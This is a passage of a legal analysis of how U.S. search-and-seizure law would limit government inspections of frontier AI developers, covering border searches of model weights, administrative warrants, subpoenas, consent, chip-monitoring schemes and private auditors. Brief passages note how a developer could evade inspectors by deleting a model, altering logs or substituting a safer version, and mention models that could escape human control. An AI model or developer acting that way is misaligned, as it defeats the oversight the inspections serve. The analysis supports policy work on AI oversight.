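If an employee took a developer's model weights abroad, a department could use this ruling to get them even if the developer had done nothing wrong. In the Second Circuit, it might not matter that the officers' real purpose was a safety inspection. In the Fourth Circuit, officers would need to suspect an offense connected to the border, and wanting to test the model for dangerous abilities wouldn't be enough. Even if they suspected an illegal export, they could usually stop it once they had identified the file, so they would have trouble justifying weeks of tests.

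Developers can avoid most of this risk by keeping weights off any device that travels. Hanna and Raymond recommend carrying clean laptops with no login details on them and using the cloud for access. Erasing data during an inspection is much riskier. In November 2025, a grand jury indicted Samuel Tunick, who had given officers at the Atlanta airport a code that wiped his phone.

### Weights sent over a network

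An employee could also send the weights to a server abroad instead of carrying them out of the country. The government's best argument for treating that transfer as a border crossing comes from *Ramsey*, in which the Supreme Court applied the same standard to mailed envelopes as to carried ones because both cross the border. Weights sent through an undersea cable also cross the border, and may do as much damage abroad as weights on a drive.

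But *Ramsey* involved physical objects that inspectors could open and find drugs in. The Court left open whether officers could read letters without a warrant, and noted that customs regulations forbade it. Anibowei's lawyers argue that if the need to find digital contraband justified searching every phone, it would also justify intercepting every communication that crosses the border. They call this result absurd, and courts would probably hesitate to accept it, because it would let the government read Americans' international emails without suspicion even though Congress has passed detailed laws on wiretaps and foreign surveillance.

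A narrower rule might avoid that result by covering only very large files that the government had reason to think were controlled weights. Officers would still have trouble applying it, because the sender would probably encrypt the file, and someone monitoring the cable would see a large transfer but not its contents. To learn what the file contained, the government would have to go to the developer, which would no longer be a border search.

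### Weights that stay in a data center

The most ambitious version of the argument would apply border authority to a data center hundreds of miles inland. If the government has put a model under export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, it could argue that inspecting the weights prevents an illegal export. American export law generally treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a developer with foreign engineers could be exporting without sending anything abroad. The government would add that the court in *Xiang* treated the loss of valuable technology as a threat to national security, and that the FBI examined the devices in that case in St. Louis.

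This argument rests on a confusion between the place where officers examine something and the event that lets them take it. Xiang's devices reached St. Louis only because officers had seized them as he was leaving the country. In *Ramsey*, the border crossing made the search reasonable, and the Second Circuit has said much the same about a traveler's decision to enter. A developer that keeps its weights in a Texas data center has made no such decision and hasn't accepted the reduced privacy that comes with international travel.

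The Supreme Court has also refused to let Congress extend the border search exception inland. In *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), Border Patrol officers without a warrant or probable cause searched a car about 25 miles north of the Mexican border. A statute allowed searches within a "reasonable distance" of the border, but the Court held that this one violated the Fourth Amendment because the car wasn't at the border or its equivalent. Similarly, an export rule that defined sharing weights with a foreign employee as an export would not make a data center equivalent to the border. Otherwise the government could conduct warrantless searches of any factory that made export-controlled machine tools or aircraft parts, simply because someone might export them.

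Foreign customers do little to change this. When someone in Paris uses a model that runs in Texas, the prompt and the answer cross the border, but the weights stay in Texas. Even a court that accepted border searches of network traffic would have no reason to extend them to the weights.

Border authority is more useful for hardware. Most advanced AI chips come from abroad, and customs officers can count them on arrival without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Those counts could help inspectors estimate a developer's computing power. Officers could also inspect servers a developer ships to an overseas data center, including any weights loaded on them. CBP's directive might not restrict that search, because it doesn't cover shipments of commercial quantities of devices. Once imported chips are installed in Texas, though, inspectors need some other legal basis for entering the building.

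## Regulatory inspections without suspicion of a crime

Inspectors may be able to enter a Texas data center as safety inspectors, even though border authority doesn't let them in. Fire, housing and workplace officials regularly check buildings without suspecting anyone of a crime, because their main aim is to find hazards and have the owner fix them. The department in the hypothetical order would say that it is doing the same with AI models. If courts agree, the department won't need evidence that the developer has done anything wrong, but it will usually still need a warrant or some other procedure that lets a neutral official review the inspection first.

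### The administrative warrant

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned from a building's manager that Roland Camara was living on the ground floor, which the building's permit allegedly didn't allow. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had a right to insist on a warrant. The Court reasoned that without one, an occupant can't tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far it may go or whether the inspector has proper authority, and can find out only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

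The Court then made this warrant much easier to get than a criminal one. Police looking for stolen goods need probable cause to think the goods are in a particular building, because a theft wouldn't justify searching a whole city. A housing inspector wants every building in the city to be safe, and occupants may not know about dangers such as faulty wiring. A judge can therefore approve an inspection under reasonable general standards, such as the time since the last visit or the condition of the area, without evidence about the building itself.

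The comparison with faulty wiring suits AI well, since a developer may not know everything its model can do. By the same reasoning, a judge could approve tests of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or of every model that inspectors haven't checked for six months. The Court relaxed the standard partly because housing inspections involve "a relatively limited invasion" of privacy. Testing a model on the developer's premises and leaving with notes is similarly limited. Copying the weights is harder to justify, because the inspector would leave with a working copy of the model.

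Eleven years later, the Court applied the same approach to workplace safety. In 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked to see the employees' work area at Bill Barlow's electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused because the inspector had no warrant.

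In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), Justice White wrote for the majority that OSHA needed a warrant to inspect a business without its consent, because the statute gave inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. The agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in each industry in an area. White didn't think requiring warrants would spoil surprise inspections, since most businesses let inspectors in voluntarily and a judge can issue a warrant without telling the business. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the majority was approving warrants without probable cause, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. He would have asked only whether the inspection program was reasonable.

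An AI department could easily produce a neutral inspection plan. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects that governments can regulate frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, by concentrating on five to ten of the biggest companies. A department that inspected all of them on the same schedule wouldn't be singling anyone out. The warrant would then protect developers mainly by limiting what inspectors could do once they arrived.

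White also distinguished inspectors from employees. A company can't stop its staff from reporting what they see at work, and the government can use those reports, but this doesn't entitle inspectors to enter the same rooms. Interviews and whistleblower programs are therefore a useful alternative to entry. Scher and Thiergart think both methods could be used to verify a wide range of claims about models, development practices and chip production.

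### Inspections that resemble police work

An agency can lose the easier standard if its inspection is really a criminal investigation. In May 2025, the government asked a federal court in Texas for an administrative warrant to let immigration agents search locked rooms at a business and seize people without lawful status. In 1981, an appeals court had allowed this kind of warrant for a raid on a business called Blackie's House of Beef.

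Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused the application. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that employers faced no penalties for hiring unauthorized workers in 1981, but have faced criminal penalties since 1986. Edison therefore considered the search "inherently criminal" and required ordinary probable cause. He also held that officials can't use an administrative warrant to seize people, and wondered whether the government had chosen one to avoid describing its targets exactly. In June he refused a second, similar application.

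If Congress made it a crime to train a dangerous model without safeguards, a developer could cite this ruling against routine inspections. But the reasoning can't extend to every law with criminal penalties. San Francisco enforced its housing code through the criminal courts, and the Supreme Court still allowed inspections under the easier standard. The purpose of the visit probably matters more than whether the law has criminal penalties. A department that tests every new model for the same dangers is conducting a safety inspection, even if it occasionally finds a crime. If the department visits one developer after a tip that the developer's managers lied to the government, it should get a criminal warrant.

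### Closely regulated industries

The government can inspect a few kinds of business without a warrant. The Supreme Court approved warrantless inspections of liquor sellers in 1970 and gun dealers in 1972, reasoning that people who enter such heavily supervised trades know that inspectors will come. In the liquor case, the Court held that agents had gone too far by breaking the lock on a storeroom, because Congress had only made it an offense to refuse entry and hadn't authorized force. S. 2938 also relies on penalties for refusal, so inspectors couldn't use it to break into a server room.

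The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked to see his license and the record he had to keep of cars and parts. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles in the yard, checked them on a police computer and found that some of the vehicles were stolen. New York law allowed the inspection without a warrant.

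The Court upheld it, six to three. It called junkyards like Burger's "closely regulated", because their owners needed a license, had to keep detailed records and faced criminal penalties. Even in such an industry, a warrantless inspection must meet three requirements:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulations to work.
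3. The law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to make owners aware that inspectors will come, and limit the time, place and scope of what inspectors do.

New York's law met all three requirements. Car thieves had cost the state's residents more than $225 million in 1976, junkyards were a major market for stolen parts, and the parts often passed through too quickly for officers to get a warrant. The law limited inspections to business hours and to the vehicles, parts and records it covered. The Court also allowed police officers to carry out the inspections.

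### Hotel registers and precompliance review

Los Angeles tried to use this exception for hotels. A city ordinance required them to record guest details such as names, license plates and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. Hotel operators who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the requirement that hotels let police inspect their guest registers. The Court held that, outside closely regulated industries, a business must generally be able to get precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers its objections before it can be penalized for refusing. Without this, Justice Sotomayor wrote, police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, and the owner could refuse only by risking arrest. She thought review would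 burden police little, since it is needed only when a hotel objects. Officers could issue administrative subpoenas on a simple form, and could guard the register until the hearing if they suspected someone would alter it.

The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had found only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. She reasoned that running a hotel isn't inherently dangerous, and that rules on licenses, taxes and clean rooms apply to many businesses. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that traffickers use motels as prisons and that letting police look through a register was a reasonable response.

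S. 2938 has the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance. At $1 million a day, a month of litigation over the weights could cost a developer at least $30 million. Congress could fix this by suspending the fines until a judge had ruled. Sotomayor's suggestion about guarding the register would also work for a model, since the developer could keep an unaltered copy and give the department only its hash until the dispute was over.

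The current Supreme Court might protect businesses less than the *Patel* majority did. Three of the four dissenters were still on the Court when it decided *Chatrie* in June 2026, but only two justices from the majority were. For now, the majority's rule still binds lower courts.

### Bird dogs and massage parlors

Lower courts have disagreed about how much *Patel* narrowed the exception. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required for most government inspection programs*, wrote at the time that the Court appeared to be restricting the older doctrine. But in 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*, and saw no fundamental change in the law. That ruling matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where most leading American developers are headquartered.

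The most detailed recent ruling, however, favored the people subject to inspection. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at the Kansas homestead where he lives with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. State law allowed inspectors to arrive without notice or a warrant, charge $200 if nobody met them within 30 minutes, and suspend the license of anyone who refused an inspection. The couple sued. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kansas, Colorado and nearby states, revived their Fourth Amendment claims.

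Hartz (2024), in *Johnson v. Smith*, set out four factors for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry
- how extensive and intrusive its regulations are
- whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly
- whether it would threaten public welfare if left unregulated

Hartz added that a law can't justify an inspection simply by ordering it. Otherwise, a legislature could remove any industry's privacy by announcing that inspectors would visit. He counted only nine states that allowed surprise warrantless inspections of boarding or training kennels, while 38 had inspection laws like the one in the junkyard case.

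The couple won at trial in June 2025. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), published by animallaw.info, Judge Kathryn Vratil found that training dogs isn't inherently dangerous and that the dogs' owners already have good reasons to watch over the kennels. Kansas officials could sometimes get a warrant in 15 minutes or less, but they had never used the administrative warrants the legislature made available in 2012. She barred routine surprise inspections of such kennels without a warrant, and the state's agriculture department told AgWeb that it was complying with the ruling.

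Vratil also ruled that Kansas couldn't require kennel owners to accept these searches as a condition of getting a license. S. 2938 would similarly bar an AI developer from deploying its model unless it complied with the department's demands. If a demand were unconstitutional, threatening to block deployment to enforce it probably would be too.

### Whether Congress can create a closely regulated industry

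AI developers don't yet qualify as closely regulated. They have no history of warrantless inspections, and the state laws on transparency and incident reporting are very different from a mining code. It is harder to say whether Congress could change this with a new statute.

The department's best support is a remark in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of stone quarries that had been under federal regulation for only about 15 years. The Court observed that if only old industries could be inspected without a warrant, a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power never could be. Hartz agreed that a new industry might qualify for warrantless inspection if it posed a substantial new threat. Many researchers think AI poses such a threat, and Scher and Thiergart write that a growing number of experts believe advanced systems could cause human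 extinction.

A developer would reply that the Court mentioned nuclear power only as an example in a case about quarries, which belonged to the older mining industry. *Burger* also involved an old industry. New York's rule on inspecting auto junkyards was only three years old when police visited, but the Court called these yards a "new branch" of the secondhand trade, which the city had inspected for at least 140 years. AI development is a new branch of the software industry, which has no such history of inspection. In a 2016 ruling that Hartz quotes, another appeals court doubted that the government could reduce a business's privacy just by ordering inspections, especially if the industry existed long before the inspection rule.

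The developer could also argue that AI is dangerous only when people misuse it. The *Patel* majority reasoned that hotels aren't intrinsically dangerous just because criminals can use them, since criminals can use practically any business premises. But gun dealers are closely regulated largely because of what their customers might do. A model that can help design a pathogen seems closer to a gun than to a hotel room, and one that can escape human control might be dangerous even without a malicious user. Hartz notes that three appeals courts treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it.

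Congress probably could make frontier AI development a closely regulated industry, but the law would need much more than an inspection clause. A law that licensed developers, set security standards, required records of every large training run and specified how often inspectors would test each model would put companies on clear notice. S. 2938 alone probably wouldn't provide that notice, because it mostly requires cooperation with the testing program itself.

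Congress would also have to define the industry carefully. A trial court upheld a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry devices that report their location to the government, reasoning that commercial fishing is closely regulated. The Fifth Circuit reversed in 2023, finding that taking tourists fishing is a different business. The owner of a data center could similarly argue that renting space to banks, hospitals and an AI developer is different from developing AI.

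### Applying the *Burger* test to AI

Suppose a court accepted that frontier developers were closely regulated. The department would still have to meet all three requirements of the *Burger* test.

The department should be able to show a substantial interest, since preventing attacks with biological weapons is at least as important as preventing car theft. But Hartz insisted that the government connect the harm to the industry it wants to regulate, and Vratil looked for evidence that the need existed when the legislature acted. The developer's best argument would be that the worst harms are still predictions, and that inspecting American companies won't stop anyone from using foreign models. A court is unlikely to require that a catastrophe happen first, and Congress could strengthen the department's case by holding hearings on what tests of existing models have found.

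Necessity would be much harder to prove. The department would point out that a developer warned of an inspection could delete a model, alter its logs or connect inspectors to a safer version within minutes. In the gun dealer case, the Supreme Court distinguished weapons, which a dealer can quickly hide, from building defects, which an owner can't quickly correct. Models are like the guns because they can be quickly hidden or changed. A hall full of AI chips is more like a building defect because it would probably be hard to hide quickly, so surprise matters less for counting chips than for testing models.

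The developer would answer that a judge can issue a warrant without notifying it, so inspectors can get a warrant and still arrive unannounced. This answer is especially strong because there are so few developers. If the department inspected eight companies four times a year, it would need at most 32 warrants a year. OSHA covered workplaces across the country and still couldn't convince the Court that getting warrants would be too difficult. The department would probably lose on this point unless it could show that warrants had failed in practice, or that some danger was too urgent to wait even an hour. In a real emergency, officials can already enter without a warrant, so the department wouldn't need the exception.

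The remaining requirement, an adequate substitute for a warrant, depends on how Congress writes the law. The mining statute was a good model because it required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and specified the standards operators had to meet. It also didn't let inspectors force their way in. If an operator refused entry, the government had to seek a court order, and the operator could raise any special privacy concerns in court. S. 2938 has no comparable rules on the frequency or limits of the department's requests. A better statute might require one inspection before each model's release and another every six months, list the dangers inspectors could test for, and forbid them to copy the weights.

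The department would therefore be wise to get administrative warrants even if Congress declared that it didn't need them. Getting them would take little effort, and without them one successful challenge could stop the whole program, as one did with the Kansas kennel inspections.

### Entering and monitoring a data center

An administrative warrant could also let inspectors enter the leased data center in the hypothetical order. The department would have to show that the developer runs a covered model there and that the department chose the site under a neutral plan. It would also have to specify which halls it wanted to enter. The building's owner could let inspectors see corridors and electrical equipment, but a landlord generally can't consent to a search of space that a tenant controls.

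Once inside, inspectors could check how the chips are connected as well as how many there are. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast information can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it couldn't efficiently be combined with thousands of other chips for a large training run. To check this limit, inspectors would need to see the cables and network equipment, but not the model. A judge would probably consider this less intrusive than copying the model's weights.

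Continuous monitoring, such as a camera that records a hall of chips for a year, is harder to fit within a warrant than a single visit to count the chips, which resembles an OSHA inspection. Other proposals would use the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their location by how quickly they answered signals from servers around the world. Belfield discusses sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A slow reply might mean that a chip was taking part in a training run the company hadn't reported, but the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the chip's work.

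In the charter boat case, the Fifth Circuit thought that requiring a tracking device appeared to be a search, which suggests that courts could treat compulsory location reports from chips the same way. Location reports from a chip that never leaves its building reveal less than a boat's, and a check that shows only whether the chip is busy reveals very little. This would help the government argue that the monitoring was reasonable, but Congress would still have to give operators a way to challenge it before they faced penalties.

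### Demanding documents instead

The department could avoid many of these problems by ordering the developer to send it records. The basic rule comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop cooperating on prices, and later demanded reports showing how they were complying. The companies complained that the agency was fishing for evidence. Justice Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

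Under *Morton Salt*, a document demand is generally valid if the agency has legal authority to make the inquiry, the demand isn't too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency normally has to go to court to enforce its demand, and that hearing gives the company the precompliance review that *Patel* requires. Powers to make such demands are common. A Justice Department report cited in *Patel* identified about 335 federal administrative subpoena powers in 2002.

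Training records would be easy to obtain under this test. A department with authority over AI safety could ask when a developer trained a model, how much computing power it used, where the data came from and what its own safety tests found. A demand for the whole training set would be easier to challenge. The demand would be definite enough, but much of the data would have nothing to do with safety, so a court could limit the department to certain collections or to searches on the developer's machines. The department might have to meet a stricter standard than *Morton Salt* to get user logs, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect some records even when a company holds them.

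The weights seem to meet the test well. The department can specify the exact file, the file is obviously relevant to what the model can do, and the developer can easily copy it. The developer's best reply is that *Morton Salt* concerned information about a company's conduct, whereas the weights are a working product. An agency that may ask how a factory uses its machines can't necessarily order the factory to send it a machine. The department would answer that some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, can demand physical objects as well as documents, and that it wants the weights only for the information it can get from testing them.

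A court might well order access to a model but refuse to order a copy of its weights. If inspectors could answer their questions by running tests at the developer's offices, a copy would give them little more relevant information and would create a serious risk of theft. *Morton Salt* doesn't require an agency to use the least intrusive method, so this outcome isn't certain. Congress could make a copy easier to justify by explaining why tests at the developer's offices wouldn't be enough.

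### The chemical weapons precedent

The United States has worked out how international inspectors can enter private property under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in effect since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from an organization in The Hague visit factories that make or use certain chemicals. Many of these chemicals, like AI chips, also have ordinary industrial uses. Belfield mentions these inspections as an example of how governments oversee technology that people could misuse.

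A treaty can't override the Fourth Amendment, so Congress wrote protections for owners into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials must first ask the owner for consent, and the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. To get one, it has to explain why inspectors selected the site, what they will examine and when they will be there.

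The act has a stricter rule for challenge inspections, which a country can request anywhere in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. If the owner refuses consent, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The treaty allows for this by requiring governments to provide as much access as they can, taking into account their constitutional rules on searches.

An AI treaty could use the same two kinds of warrant. Inspectors would visit declared data centers on a regular schedule under administrative warrants, and they would need a criminal warrant to search for a suspected secret training run elsewhere. Congress would have to make secret training runs a crime, or a judge couldn't find probable cause. Another country's suspicion might not be enough for probable cause, particularly if its evidence came from spies it didn't want to expose. This gap could be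 larger for AI than for chemicals. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread a training run across many sites, so inspectors might need to monitor relatively small data centers.

The chemical treaty also protects business secrets. During a challenge inspection, a site can cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and ask that sample analysis show only whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. An AI inspection could similarly report only a pass or a fail. When the Senate approved the treaty, it insisted that samples taken in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. The Senate would presumably want at least as much protection for model weights, because anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model, while a chemical sample isn't enough to run the factory.

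Regulatory inspections are least comparable to AI inspections in their timing. Routine inspections of industrial chemical plants generally last one to four days, and chemicals may leave traces that inspectors can find long after production ends. A finished training run may leave no evidence in a data center except records that the operator can alter. AI verification would therefore depend more on permanent monitoring, which a warrant for a short visit wouldn't authorize.

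Belfield suggests that governments could let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Companies would have a strong reason to agree, but the Kansas ruling shows that the government may not be able to make consent a condition of buying chips if the monitoring would otherwise be an unreasonable search.

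## Voluntary access and private auditors

The government doesn't need a warrant if the developer agrees to an inspection. It also may not need one if a private auditor examines the model and reports the findings, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting for it. Federal AI policy in 2026 has relied mostly on consent, while a major House bill relies on auditors. In both cases, a court might have to decide how much choice the developer really had.

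### What counts as consent

In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court held that consent to a search can be valid even if the police don't tell people they can refuse. A police officer in Sunnyvale, California, had stopped a car with a burned-out headlight and asked Joe Alcala, whose brother owned the car, for permission to search it. Alcala said "Sure, go ahead" and helped open the trunk. Police found three stolen checks under a seat. To decide whether consent was voluntary, judges look at all the circumstances, including the person's education and how the police asked. Consent isn't voluntary if the police got it through force or a threat, even an implied one.

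In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), four white officers went to the house of Hattie Leath, a 66-year-old Black woman whose grandson they suspected of rape. One said he had a search warrant, so she let them in, and they found a rifle. Prosecutors later relied on her consent instead of a warrant. The Court held that she hadn't consented, because an officer who claims to have a warrant is effectively telling the occupant that she has no right to resist. It also held that the government must prove consent was voluntary.

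An AI developer has lawyers, so it would struggle to argue that it didn't know it could refuse. *Bumper* would help it more if an official wrongly said that the law required access, although a judge might expect a large company to check the claim.

Consent covers only what a reasonable person would have understood from the conversation. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the Court held that an officer who had said he was looking for drugs in a car could open a paper bag on its floor, but suggested that he couldn't have broken into a locked briefcase. Similarly, a developer that lets officials test a model's hacking abilities hasn't agreed to let them copy the weights or try to extract personal information.

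Withdrawing consent may not help much once the government has a copy. In *United States v. Megahed* (2009), a father let the FBI copy a family computer and later withdrew his consent. A federal judge in Florida held that agents could still search the copy. A developer that shares its weights should therefore get a written deadline for deleting the copy. The Stored Communications Act restricts voluntary disclosure of user logs, so a developer can't freely share those.

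### Voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told federal agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The review must include "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

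The order also says it doesn't authorize a mandatory licensing or approval system. Under *Schneckloth*, this is good evidence that a developer takes part voluntarily, because the government has told it in writing that it can refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could miss important models if major developers decline. Companies that take part might face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their own safety test results.

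The order doesn't define "access." It could mean sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers or receiving a copy of the weights. Under *Jimeno*, the scope of consent depends on what a reasonable person would have understood, so both sides should specify the kind of access before a review begins.

Law firms have questioned how voluntary the system is. Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial institutions it creates. HSF Kramer goes further and argues that the threat of export controls makes it risky for developers to opt out.

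### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer describes this as the first time the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The ban covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's foreign employees.

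The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate citizens from foreigners, so it turned the models off for everyone. It worked with the government on its concerns instead of suing. On June 26 the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

The directive restricted who could use the models but didn't demand access to them, so it wasn't itself a search. But it may lead another developer to agree to an inspection out of fear that the government will shut down its product. Whether that fear makes consent involuntary depends on what the government has threatened and why.

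Lower courts generally let police say they will seek a warrant if someone refuses a search, as long as they have grounds for one. By analogy, if export law allowed officials to restrict a dangerous model, they could probably tell its developer that they would do so unless tests showed it was safe. The developer's consent would look much less voluntary if officials had no real concern about the model and threatened export controls only to get access to the company.

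A developer could also cite *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). A New York regulator had allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit against her continue, because officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing someone else's speech. That is a First Amendment rule, but a judge might apply similar reasoning to an official who used an unrelated permit or contract to pressure a developer into an inspection.

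Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence of coercion. It shows that the government can cut off a company's main product within hours, which makes even an unspoken threat believable. But HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce risks. The cutoff therefore wasn't obviously punishment for refusing to cooperate, and Anthropic's cooperation didn't prevent it.

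Press reports from around June 25, which HSF Kramer cites, suggest a clearer example of implied pressure. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations. Anthropic's models were still under export controls at the time, so OpenAI would have understood what might happen if it refused without being told. The request concerned the model's release, but a judge could find the same pressure behind a request to inspect a model.

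On the public evidence, a court would probably still treat participation in the review as voluntary. Businesses commonly have a general fear of powerful regulators, and if that fear invalidated consent, nearly all voluntary inspections would be unlawful. A message from an official linking an export decision to access to the weights could change the result.

The government has more freedom to require inspections when it is a customer. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let officials inspect his accounts. The Supreme Court held that he had given up any privacy claim in the records related to his contracts, although it later vacated the judgment for another reason. An agency buying AI services could likewise ask for a right to test the model it uses. Such a contract term is easier to defend than the licensing condition that the Kansas kennel owners defeated, because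 a developer can refuse a government contract and still sell to everyone else.

### Consent from a data center operator

The developer in the hypothetical order leases its data center from another company, so the department might ask that company for permission instead. Under *United States v. Matlock* (1974), someone can consent to a search of shared property if they have joint access to it or control of it for most purposes. This is why one roommate can usually let police into a shared living room.

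Permission to enter a space doesn't necessarily include authority to consent to a search of it. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk unlocked a guest's room for police investigating a robbery. The Supreme Court held that the clerk couldn't consent for the guest, even though hotel staff could enter the room to clean it. If a developer keeps its own servers in a locked cage at a data center, the center's technicians are in much the same position as hotel staff. They may enter to replace a broken part, but this doesn't entitle them to show the servers' contents to inspectors.

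Cloud computing is a harder case because the operator owns the machines and the developer rents time on them. The operator can let inspectors examine its own chips when no customer is using them. But the operator doesn't normally use the developer's model or share control over it, so it probably can't consent to a search of the weights. A contract that let the operator examine customers' files for many purposes would weaken this conclusion.

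Police can sometimes rely on consent from a person who only appears to have authority. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), after a woman used her key to let officers into an apartment they believed she shared. Data center inspectors could rarely rely on such consent, since they would know the building had tenants.

The operator can still be very useful to inspectors because it probably has its own records of how many chips the developer rents and how much electricity they use. It can generally share these records under *Miller*, the bank records case. *Chatrie* doesn't clearly help the developer because the records describe a company's use of machines, not a person's private life. A confidentiality clause might let the developer sue the operator for breach of contract, but it wouldn't make the operator's disclosure a government search.

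### The September accord and private searches

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
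3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the controls teams and both sets of auditors

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalizing self-regulation while leaving open the possibility of later laws. Signing the accord doesn't give the government consent to search anything. An auditor that a company hires under the accord and that reports to the company's board is a private party, so the Fourth Amendment wouldn't apply to its work.

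The auditor might later give its findings to the government. Trump has said he may set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board would want audit reports and could probably read them without a warrant. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals broke into a man's safes and gave his papers to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court held that the government could keep the papers because no official had taken part in the theft.

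In *Jacobsen*, the Supreme Court considered how far officials can go after a private search. Federal Express employees had opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder inside a tube. They put the bags back and called federal agents. The Court held that an agent could open the package again without a warrant because he learned nothing the employees hadn't already learned.

Officials can't use a private search to justify a wider one. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered boxes of films to the wrong company, and employees opened them and saw labels suggesting the films were obscene. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Court found this unlawful because the employees had looked only at the outside of the films.

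Suppose an auditor asked a model 500 questions about pathogens and gave the government the answers and a copy of the model. Officials could read the answers, and under *Jacobsen* could perhaps repeat the same questions. Asking it new questions about nerve agents would be more like watching the films in *Walter*, because nobody would yet have seen those answers. Keeping the copy might also be a seizure, so the government would be much safer accepting the auditor's report than the model.

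### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would make private auditing a legal duty. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its contents come from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Congress hadn't passed it by early December, so it faces the same January deadline as S. 2938.

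The July text divides developers into three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous 36 months. Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of those below them.

| Tier | Who it covers | Outside review | Main reports to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None required | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |
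| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Audit report, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor | Full assessment at least every six months, and supporting materials on request |

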